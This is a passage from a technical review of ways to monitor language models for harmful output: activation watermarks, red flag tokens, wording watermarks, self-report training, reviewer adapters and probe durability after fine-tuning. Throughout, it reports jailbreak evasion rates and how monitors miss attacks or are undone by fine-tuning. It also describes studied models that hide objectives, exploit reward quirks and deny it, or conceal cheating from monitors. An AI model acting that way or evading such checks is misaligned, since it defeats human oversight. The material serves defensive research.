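| Jailbroken (encodings, altered spelling) | 64% (0.72) | 61% (0.93) | 33% (0.97) | 46% (0.93) |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 85% (0.82) | 77% (0.87) | 86% (0.87) | 67% (0.92) |
| Multilingual (nine other languages) | 66% (0.44) | 39% (0.92) | 62% (0.95) | 34% (0.96) |
| AutoDAN (automated search for wording) | 90% (0.41) | 88% (0.79) | 75% (0.87) | 68% (0.90) |

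The watermark has the lowest evasion rate on three of the four attacks. The exception is Jailbroken, where the watermark missed 46% of harmful responses and the ordinary probe missed 33%. Aremu and colleagues don't explain why. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the watermark did well on translated requests. Averaged over all four attacks, the watermark missed 54%, compared with 64% for the probe, 66% for Qwen3Guard and 76% for Llama Guard 3.

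The watermark's gain of ten percentage points over a probe is useful, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it. The researchers included the probe to isolate the effect of the secret key, but only the watermark also involved fine-tuning the model to separate harmful from harmless text. Fine-tuning towards a public direction might have done just as well on attacks like these, which don't try to avoid the monitor. Refitting the probe on the watermarked model would also be informative. If the refitted probe caught more than the watermark score did, the developer would be losing accuracy by looking only along w.

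The text guards did far worse here than in Guan and colleagues' tests, where a smaller Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.996. On two of these attacks, Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful and harmless responses worse than chance. The choice of attacks evidently affects the results at least as much as the choice of monitor, so the watermark's figures may not hold for other jailbreaks either.

The method carries over to other models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the watermark's AUROC on the same four attacks ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. With unchanged settings, Llama and Mistral models came within two points of the Qwen models. That last test was easier than the jailbreaks because it used held-out examples from BeaverTails, the dataset the watermark was trained on.

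### How an AUROC of 0.90 allows 68% evasion

The watermark has an AUROC of 0.90 on AutoDAN but misses 68% of harmful responses, much as in the bell-curve example from the first section. Two equally wide bell curves with that AUROC have means 1.81 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the average harmful response falls below it and isn't flagged.

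| False positive rate | Harmful responses caught, for two equal bell curves with AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

The watermark caught 32% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, almost exactly what the curves predict. AUROC averages the share of harmful cases caught over false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where a company would have to operate, makes up only a hundredth of the average.

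For the same reason, monitors with similar AUROCs can miss different shares of harmful responses. On Jailbroken, Qwen3Guard and the watermark both had an AUROC of 0.93, but Qwen3Guard missed 61% of harmful responses and the watermark missed 46%. The watermark's clearest success was on Multilingual, where its AUROC was only 0.01 higher than the probe's. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, the evasion rates would be 44% for the watermark and 50% for the probe. The measured rates were 34% and 62%, so far fewer of the watermark's harmful scores must have been close to its highest harmless ones.

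On AutoDAN, the hardest attack, training widened the gap between harmful and harmless scores only slightly. By the same conversion, the ordinary probe's AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of 1.59 standard deviations, and the watermark raised this to 1.81. Aremu and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks that produce only a weak watermark, whose scores overlap the highest harmless ones. With the first section's mix of a million harmless responses and a thousand harmful ones, about one alarm in 32 would be real.

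### What the watermark costs

Aremu and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and measured the average effect on seven standard tests.

| Test | Original model | Watermarked model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 53.7% | 53.8% | +0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 43.0% | 42.7% | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 64.8% | 64.2% | −0.6 |
| MATH-Hard (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 48.3% | −1.3 |
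| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.5% | 75.1% | −1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.6% | 74.9% | −1.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3% | 80.1% | −2.2 |

The average loss is about one point. The change on GSM8K is about as large as its standard deviation across seeds (1.8 points), but the loss on HumanEval is nearly twice HumanEval's standard deviation. Programming and mathematics scores may have fallen most because the training data came only from BeaverTails, so the KL penalty never directly protected the model's output on code or equations. Adding code and equations to the harmless examples would be an obvious remedy. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score stayed at 82%.

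False alarms are the other drawback. The 1% false positive rate applies to harmless responses like those used to set the threshold. Aremu and colleagues show a refusal that the monitor correctly did not flag, but they give no false positive rate for refusals overall or for answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Ordinary probes and circuit breakers both handled such questions badly, and a watermark trained on similar labels could have the same problem.

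### A separate direction for each policy

A single watermark can show that a response broke some rule, but not which one. Since random directions barely overlap, a developer can draw one for each policy and check which the response matches best. With 20 random directions in 3,584 dimensions, all 190 pairs should be within about three degrees of a right angle.

To test this, Aremu and colleagues invented 20 people, each with a name, a date and place of birth, a short biography and a password-like secret. They fine-tuned the model to memorise these details. The same training pulled the activations towards a person's own direction whenever the model revealed that person's information, and away from all 20 directions on harmless requests. They replaced the KL penalty with ordinary next-token training, because the model now had to learn new information.

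The monitor averages a response's cosines with each of the 20 directions. It raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and identifies the person whose direction produced that average. When the model had disclosed someone's details, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers attribute the errors to responses in which the watermark was weak, as the keys overlap too little to explain them.

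They also tested each direction separately as an alarm for one person. On average, a direction caught 80% of cases at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although the paper's introduction gives that rate as 0.1%. The harmless prompts included 10,000 ordinary ones and 1,900 about the other people. A 0.01% rate allows about one false alarm across that set, so the threshold depends on one or two responses.

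Even so, the signal is far stronger than on the jailbreaks. Catching 80% at a 0.01% false-positive rate corresponds to bell curves about 4.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.8 for AutoDAN. But synthetic secrets make the task easier. The model learned each secret and its watermark in the same training run, whereas it learns about weapons or malware during pretraining, long before any watermark is added. Each secret also belongs to exactly one person, but real policies overlap. For example, a response that helps someone break into a chemical plant's computers could match the directions for both cybercrime and chemical weapons.

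A developer who knows the exact secrets can search the output for them, so the watermark would help most when the model paraphrases or encodes what it reveals. Attribution would be more valuable for real policies, where there is no fixed string to search for, but Aremu and colleagues tested it only on the invented people.

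## Can a model be trained to flag forbidden content itself?

Probes and activation watermarks require someone to read the model's activations and compute a score from them. A developer can instead train the model to report forbidden content or conduct in its output. The report can be a single token, a statistical pattern in the wording, an answer to a question, or a written review.

### The red flag token

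A red flag token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary that occurs in no ordinary text. Training teaches the model to give it a high probability whenever the answer is harmful or about to become harmful. The developers of the method tested it in 2025 on three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 and a Mistral model. The loss has three terms:

loss = 8 × (change on harmless text) + 1 × (change after the flag) + 3 × (−ln p)

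where p is the probability of the flag within a harmful answer. The last term is large when p is near zero and vanishes as p approaches 1. The two "change" terms are KL penalties, and the first covers harmless conversations. Since the original model never predicts the flag, this term also discourages false alarms.

The middle term keeps the text after the flag the same as what the original model would have written, so a harmless answer continues normally after a mistaken flag. It also lets the developer add the flag to a model that already has refusal training without changing how it refuses. Some related methods do change what follows. One trains the model to print a reset token and then refuse, so every mistaken reset deprives the user of an answer. Another has the model announce at the start whether it will refuse or respond, which is too early to catch an answer that turns harmful halfway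 through.

A simplified calculation shows how the terms compete. If the trained model gives the flag probability p and reduces all other probabilities by the same factor, one common form of the KL penalty is −ln(1 − p).

| Probability of the flag | Loss if the passage is harmful | Loss if the passage is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| 27% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 18.4 |

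If the model can't tell whether a passage is harmful, and half of such passages are, the average loss is lowest at p = 3/(3 + 8), or 27%. The flag's probability therefore differs from the probability of harm, because it also depends on the weights in the loss and on the mix of training examples.

The provider therefore has to set the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless responses, as with a probe. Reading the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The provider can record the flag's probability and then exclude the flag from the tokens the software may pick, so users never see it.

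Waiting for the flag to appear in the text would be less reliable than monitoring its probability. A flag with a 0.1% probability at each step of a harmless 300-token answer has a 26% chance of appearing at least once. When monitoring, the provider can ignore such low probabilities and look for a sustained rise.

The model learned the flag from single exchanges, but the flag also worked in longer conversations. In one test, a discussion of a Californian climate law was followed by a request for bomb-making instructions, and the testers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The flag's probability stayed low during the harmless exchanges and rose sharply at the harmful one. Across many conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, the signal did not weaken with length. These conversations are an easier test than the ones Bullwinkel and colleagues used on circuit breakers, in which the harm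 emerged gradually, and they are short compared with the transcript of an agent at work.

The flag also worked in Japanese, which Llama 3 doesn't officially support. With a few examples in the prompt, the models could use the flag as a cue to stop and reflect, then either abandon a harmful answer or dismiss a false alarm. When the flag is used this way, the text is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

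The flag worked well when attackers supplied the start of a harmful answer or used automated tools to reword requests. It worked much less well against attackers with full access to the model's weights, who could break the link between harmful text and the flag. The developers warn that the method has many settings to tune, learns only the idea of harm in its training data, and should not be the only safeguard. They can store the training in a LoRA adapter and reapply it after fine-tuning.

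### Watermarks in the wording

A watermark spreads the warning over the whole answer. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to watermark only one kind of text, which was French in their main experiments. The aim was to let companies recognise unauthorised copies of their models. A developer could instead train a model to watermark harmful content.

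At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the watermark makes green ones more likely. Gloaguen and colleagues trained three models to imitate these probabilities on French text. On other text, a second loss adds up every increase in a token's probability over its probability in the original model. If three tokens go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%, this loss is 0.1, because only the first token's probability increased. Average benchmark accuracy stayed the same for two models and fell by one point for the third.

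Anyone with the key can test a text by counting its green tokens. Leaving out a correction for variance, the test statistic is

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

where g is the green share of the text, γ is the share expected without a watermark, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose γ is 50% and the watermark raises the green share to 58%. A 1% false positive rate requires z to exceed 2.33.

| Length of answer | Typical z | Share of watermarked answers caught |
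|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.1 | 12% |
| 200 tokens | 2.3 | 47% |
| 800 tokens | 4.5 | 99% |

The watermark worked so well as a fingerprint because the test used a lot of text. Gloaguen and colleagues combined replies to 1,000 questions, each up to 200 tokens long. With 200,000 tokens, even a green share of 50.5% gives z = 4.5. They detected the watermark in every test, including after fine-tuning on French conversations, although that training weakened the signal in each reply. A monitor for harmful answers usually has only one answer to check, and the most dangerous part of it may be short.

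Harmful instructions may also be a difficult subject to watermark, because code and exact quantities leave the model very little choice of wording. A boost that multiplies a green token's odds by 7.4 raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that subjects that leave the model little choice of wording need more queries.

The watermark also depended partly on the language of the question. When the researchers made the models answer French questions in English, the replies still carried a weaker watermark. If a harm watermark depended on the question in the same way, it might also appear in refusals of harmful requests. The advantage of a watermark over a flag token is that it remains in text copied elsewhere, where the model's probabilities are no longer available.

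### Training a model to admit things

Flags and watermarks require examples of the forbidden content, but verified examples of covert misconduct are scarce. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained a model to admit factual mistakes and tested whether it would also admit to hidden objectives. They call the method self-report fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, made by using each of 385 school-level questions twice. In one version, the model answers correctly and then says yes when asked whether its answer was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and then says no. None of the conversations mentions a secret objective.

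The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one, the model planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, they asked the model to choose between "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user" and a denial. The original GPT-4.1 always chose the denial. The fine-tuned model averaged an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its false positive rate was between 0 and 1%.

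That false positive rate comes from control runs in which the model had no hidden objective. Many companies give their assistants confidential but legitimate instructions, such as not discussing a future product, and a model trained this way might report those too. The admissions also depended on the question. The model was much less likely to report that its behaviour could cause harm, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking flights with an expensive airline, weren't obviously harmful.

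An admission can reveal more than a score. By asking three further questions, Li and colleagues recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the hidden objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When they also gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it let slip that it had a secret, the share of true details recovered did not change significantly in three of the four tasks.

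The training worked best when the model learned to admit errors it had also learned to make. When the researchers trained only the admissions, with the wrong answers already in the conversation, the fine-tuned model revealed no details of its objectives. Another experiment used difficult questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Much of the effect remained when the model was trained to confirm the false answers it believed, but most of it disappeared when the model was trained to confirm the correct ones. This suggests that the model learned to report what it believed, rather than simply to say "no" after errors.

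Part of the result may also be explained by the model becoming less obedient to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, since admitting a confidential objective means disobeying them. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the fine-tuned model followed the system prompt in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues traced this drop to training on false answers, and think it contributed to the admissions but wasn't the main cause. A test in which the model can be honest without disobeying would settle the matter better.

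The fine-tuned model still carried out its hidden objectives and evaded a text monitor as often as before. These objectives were in its prompt, so it could easily describe them. A model that learned an objective gradually through training might pursue it without being able to describe it.

Li and colleagues also had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks and showed the transcripts to the fine-tuned version, to avoid changing the working model. Detection fell slightly, recovery of details fell more, and the cover story became effective.

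### A separate reviewer inside the same model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, build this separation into their method. They train a reviewer, which they call an honest persona, into a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers. Then they switch the adapter on and insert a prompt asking for an honest review, and the model writes an assessment ending in PASS or FAIL. The provider removes the review before the conversation continues. The adapter therefore can't affect the answers, so a developer can train the reviewer to flag problems as readily as they want without making the assistant worse.

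The training data had to contain misconduct that was hard to see in the text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one encouraging a fault such as flattery. It then compared the answers and wrote a review of each, with access to the prompt that had produced it. After filtering, Dietz and colleagues had 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 topics.

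They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. For example, the model mentions the populations of countries in brackets because it has learned that this earns a higher reward. An outside reader cannot tell that this is misconduct.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
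|---|---|---|
| The same model, no review training | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Adapter on throughout the review pass | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Adapter on throughout, no training on reward exploits | 96.3% | 4.4% |
| Adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 8.5% |
| Adapter on only after the answer, no training on reward exploits | 96.6% | 22.0% |

The fourth row is the most impressive because it shows that training on other faults carried over to this one. The comparison with ordinary Llama is less informative than it looks, because that model also had no review training. Giving it the same training would show how much a reviewer can learn from the text alone. But the written reviews are good evidence of inside knowledge, because they often named the invented quirks, which the adapter's training data never mentioned.

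The last two rows give some evidence about how the reviewer gets this knowledge. When the adapter is on only after the answer, it reads the activations the model computed while answering. When it is on throughout, the model has to process the conversation again, and the adapter changes the activations as it does. This version takes more compute but was more accurate. Reading the model's original activations therefore wasn't necessary for the best results, and the adapter may help by making signs of misconduct easier to find. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of several review prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

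The reviewer was also more accurate than linear probes. On Qwen3-14B, it scored 93.9% on topics from training and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for the probes. However, reviewers detected fabricated statistics poorly unless their training had included them, possibly because the model doesn't represent an invented number as false when writing it.

A false positive rate of 4.7% suits an audit better than continuous monitoring. On a million harmless responses, it would produce 47,000 false alarms, each after an extra pass through the model and a written review. The verdicts were also less reliable than the reviews. The reviewer sometimes described an exploit accurately, then argued that it was legitimate and wrote PASS. The reviewer never passed a harmful answer in 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, but jailbreaks aimed at the reviewer took about four tries on average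 to succeed.

Researchers have also trained agents to report their own covert misbehaviour.

### Making written reasoning more informative

Models that reason in writing before they answer already produce a kind of running report. Anwar and colleagues developed a training method mainly to help monitors that read this reasoning. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's answer more predictable, and it improved probes as a side effect. The reward doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no particular monitor to learn to fool. The reward also stops increasing once the reasoning is informative enough, so training concentrates on the least informative examples.

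The researchers tested whether this could repair models whose reasoning had become misleading. One was a programming model that cheated to pass the tests it could see and had learned to hide the cheating from a monitor. The other answered customers' questions and concealed product defects. It had learned to obscure its reasoning through training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down.

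| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Misconduct caught by the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Responses with undetected misconduct | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row multiplies the share of responses with misconduct by the share of misconduct missed. The customer-support figures cover only cases where the product had a defect. In the programming test, most of the improvement came from less cheating, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

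Longer reasoning doesn't explain the result. Coding models rewarded only for writing more reached a similar length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of their cheating. The penalty on changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning mattered more. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other responses. In customer support, however, training without the penalty eliminated the false denials.

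The method also works on models with no such fault. On HarmBench, it raised a text monitor's balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6% at predicting from unfinished reasoning whether the answer would be safe. The monitor is therefore useful as a supplement but far from reliable. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

### How an announcement differs from an internal signature

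A monitor can read an internal signature whether or not the model would admit anything, but a model that has learned to conceal its aims could stop admitting them. A prompt instruction was enough to make GPT-4.1 deny its hidden objectives. Self-report fine-tuning changed that tendency, but later training that rewards strict confidentiality would work against this. A written review has the same weakness, although keeping the reviewer in a separate adapter lets a developer train the assistant without rewarding the reviewer for silence.

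The red flag token falls between the two. A model computes each token's score from its final activation, and for the flag this is essentially

score = u · h

where h is the activation and u is the flag's own list of weights. This is the formula for a linear probe. The provider reads the score without waiting for the model to print anything, so the flag is in effect a probe built into the vocabulary. But unlike a probe's score, the flag's score competes with those of all other tokens to determine what the model writes.

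That competition makes the flag vulnerable to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the training text and lowers the others, and the downward push on the flag's score is proportional to the flag's current probability. The push is tiny on harmless text, where that probability might be 0.1%, but 900 times as strong on a harmful example that continues without the flag, where it might be 90%. So fine-tuning on harmful answers directly trains the model not to raise the flag. It doesn't directly train away a watermark in the middle layers, because the loss doesn't measure the watermark, but it can still disturb those activations as a side effect.

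## Does the signature survive further fine-tuning?

Models usually change after someone fits a monitor to them. Developers tune base models to follow instructions or train them on the written reasoning of stronger models, and customers fine-tune them on their own data. Even when this training doesn't target the monitor, it changes the model's weights and therefore the activations that the monitor reads.

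A monitor can stop working after further fine-tuning because the original probe no longer fits or because the signature is gone. If the probe just fits poorly, refitting it or setting a new threshold can restore the monitor. If the signature is gone, the developer has to train it in again. Most of the measurements are of ordinary probes, which detect distinctions that models learn without special training.

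### Ordinary probes on a model's successors

In October 2026, Tsatsos applied harmful-request probes fitted to four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. The table gives AUROCs on kinds of XSTest prompt that were absent from the probes' training data.

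| Base model | Successor | Original probe on base model | Original probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
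| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The largest loss was 0.011, and the original probe did slightly better on five of the eight successors than on the base model. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results are less certain than their consistency suggests, because the test has only 450 prompts and its rounds share most of their training data. For one distilled model, the uncertainty range includes a loss of 0.045.

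The last column shows how far the successor's safety direction, the difference between a model's average activations for unsafe and safe prompts, turned away from the base model's. This angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe. On the distilled models, the original linear probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance between harmful and harmless scores that a refitted probe gets. If the two groups formed round clouds of equal size, a 35° turn would leave only cos 35°, or 82%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. Directions for unrelated distinctions, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", also rotated by similar amounts.

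A small drop in AUROC can mean a much larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. Suppose harmful and harmless scores start 3 standard deviations apart and the original probe keeps 88% of that distance. Its AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.969, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe catches 62% of harmful cases instead of 75%.

Tsatsos also ran a preliminary check on models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUROCs changed by at most 0.002. These models had changed too little to show how heavier reinforcement learning would affect a probe.

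### When the threshold no longer fits

False alarm rates changed much more than AUROCs did. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models. The same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

This can happen when an update raises all the scores together. The ranking stays the same, but more harmless cases cross the threshold. The table shows the effect of shifting two bell curves, 3 standard deviations apart, while the threshold stays fixed where it originally gave 1% false positives.

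| Shift in all scores (standard deviations) | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 57% |
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 88% |

The upward shift adds about 24,000 false alarms per million harmless responses, which a provider would soon notice. The downward shift is more dangerous, because the only visible sign is that the monitor raises fewer alarms.

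*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) scores the same prompts before and after an update with the threshold held fixed. Between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two. The paper cites Das and Fioretto, who found that probes became less accurate at most layers after instruction tuning. They recommend refitting probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after updates. Resetting a threshold is easier than refitting a probe because it needs only harmless examples.

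Other updates do more damage to probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that the original probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning and that refitting them recovered most of the loss. The model usually still represented the distinction, but in a different way. Probes for private information lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning aimed at privacy, so an update may be especially disruptive when it targets what the probe monitors. This doesn't always hold, since probes that distinguish refusal from compliance stayed comparatively stable after safety fine-tuning.

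In that study, probes on responses lost at least as much accuracy as probes on prompts, the only kind Tsatsos tested. The study also found that LoRA fine-tuning on top of weights compressed to 4 bits did more damage than the compression alone, so a provider can't assume that fine-tuning does little damage just because it takes little compute.

### Moving a monitor to another model

Sometimes the successor is a different model altogether, and its activations may hold the same information in different coordinates. Suppose a probe with weights (2, −1) gives the activation (3, 4) a score of 2, and a new model swaps the two numbers and doubles them, giving (8, 6). The old probe would now give a score of 10, but a probe with weights (−0.5, 1) would give 2 again. Anyone who knows how the coordinates changed can calculate the new weights without labelled examples.

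In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that such a translation exists between the final layers of any two models with identical outputs, provided that the activations and output weights use every available dimension. Real models don't have identical outputs, so Lee and Kondor estimated the translation by running both models on unlabelled text. They kept only the directions that 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B read, then tested the translated probes on other models.

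| Concept | Qwen2.5-7B (original probe) | Qwen2.5-14B (translated) | Mistral-7B (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 |

Translation worked well within the Qwen family. On Mistral, the sentiment probe worked about as well as before, but the jailbreak probe became almost useless as an alarm. A provider could not have predicted that failure from the sentiment probe's results, so Lee and Kondor say that translated monitors need further validation before use.

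Their method gives a partial warning when a concept lies outside the set of probes. When they left privacy violations out of the set, the translated privacy probe's AUROC fell to about 0.68 on both models they tested. Translating the whole activation instead gave 0.93 and 0.95. They count cases like this as "silent failures" of whole-activation translation because a provider without labelled examples had no reason to expect the monitors to work. This seems harsh, since the monitors did work.

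A trained signature cannot be translated into a model that never had the training. Qwen and Mistral both learned the concept of toxicity from ordinary text, but in a newly pretrained model, the secret direction of an activation watermark has no connection with harm. The developer would have to repeat the watermark training, because only a successor fine-tuned from the watermarked model could inherit the signature.

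### Keeping a trained signature through fine-tuning

Aremu and colleagues did not test whether their activation watermark survives later fine-tuning. They varied the key, the attacks and the base model, but evaluated each model right after watermark training.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't directly train the watermark away, but nothing in it protects the watermark either. Tsatsos's probes may have lasted so well because a model's natural distinction between harmful and harmless requests helps it predict text. A randomly chosen direction doesn't help with prediction, so a watermark could drift more easily than the directions in those tests.

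The direct test of whether the watermark survives is to score the fine-tuned model's responses with the original key. A refitted probe would be misleading because it might do equally well on a model that had lost its watermark completely. The ordinary probe in the same study used no watermark, and its AUROCs were close to the watermark's.

A developer can also keep the signature out of reach during fine-tuning. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, stored the training for their red flag token in a LoRA adapter. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on harmful examples, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might, and then added the adapter:

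final weights = original weights + customer's changes + flag adapter

Fine-tuning on harmful answers normally trains a model not to raise the flag. Here the adapter was absent during that training, so nothing pushed the flag's probability down. The experiment shows that a stored flag still works in the fine-tuned model, but not that a flag already in the model would survive the training.

The restored flag again distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold on the flag's probability caught more harmful answers but raised more false alarms. An alternative flag, which the model had learned to produce only at the start of an answer, did significantly worse, and adding its adapter more than once didn't help. Xhonneux and colleagues also stored an adapter from adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks. This adapter restored much of the model's resistance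 and worked well alongside the flag, but it had no adjustable threshold.

These results come from 159 harmful and 159 harmless prompts. One false alarm is 0.6% of the harmless set, so the test provides little evidence about a false positive rate of 1% and none about 0.1%. The researchers also counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence, so the results measure the model's overall protection, not how often prompts evade the flag.

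Adding the flag adapter did not undo useful training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the model's GSM8K score from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% with the adapter added once and 59.4% with it added twice. This test measured only mathematics, so it does not show how well the flag works after harmless fine-tuning. The approach also depends on the provider assembling the final model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the adapter out.

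### When fine-tuning undoes safety training

Small safety updates can be fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* disables refusals in Llama 3 8B, then trains the model to produce activations that harmfulness probes score as harmless, updating the probes as the model changes. An appendix tests how further fine-tuning affects the resulting models. The table gives the average harmfulness of their answers to 40 dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

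| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless data only | After data that was 20% to 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Trained against 16 nonlinear probes, updated at each step | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Trained against 16 nonlinear probes, refitted from scratch at each step | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.81–0.87 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone removed the protection from the probe-trained models but left ordinary Llama almost unchanged. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode a small LoRA update. The comparison puts the probe-trained models at a disadvantage, because without that update they had no working refusals. Ordinary Llama also lost its protection when the data included harmful conversations.

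Robustness to one change in the weights did not predict robustness to another. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals raised ordinary Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the harmfulness of the model in the second row by only 0.04. That model still failed after fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

This test measured only what the models wrote, so probes might still have detected the harmful answers. But developers usually also add watermarks and warning flags through small updates, so the result is a good reason to test whether they survive harmless fine-tuning as well as attacks.

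Further fine-tuning probably counteracts circuit breakers more directly than it does watermarks. When a breaker fires, it makes a coherent harmful answer improbable, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes that same kind of text more probable. Results for RMU, an older method, give a rough idea of what to expect. Shilov and colleagues found that a small model relearned biology much faster after RMU than after their own method. Tamper-resistant training is meant to counter this by altering the weights during safety training, much as an attacker would, so that the model learns to stay safe despite the changes.

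A provider could instead train a new circuit breaker on each successor, but that may not work either. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tried this on four reasoning models in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Reasoning model | Original | New circuit breaker | SafeReAct |
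|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 45% | 47% | 1% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 41% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 23% | 17% | 0% |

The breaker clearly helped only the Llama model. The researchers think this is because the Qwen-based models write in a style too different from the breaker's training examples. If so, a developer would need to collect new harmful answers from each successor model before retraining a breaker, and perhaps before retraining a signature.

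SafeReAct, Li and colleagues' own method, is based on evidence that reasoning training hides a model's safety behaviour without destroying it. When they disabled neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safety, the models became much safer. Disabling random neurons did not have this effect. SafeReAct trains a small LoRA adapter to bring the full model's activations on harmful requests closer to those of the version with the disabled neurons. GSM8K scores fell by at most two points. Li and colleagues had used JailbreakBench to choose which neurons to disable, which inflates the results in the table, but harmful answers also fell on XSTest, from 8–27% to 2–5%.

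So a model that has started giving harmful answers may still retain most of what it learned in safety training. Similarly, a model that has stopped showing its signature could still retain most of what it learned in signature training. In that case, a round of training much shorter than the original might restore the signature.

### What a provider would have to measure again

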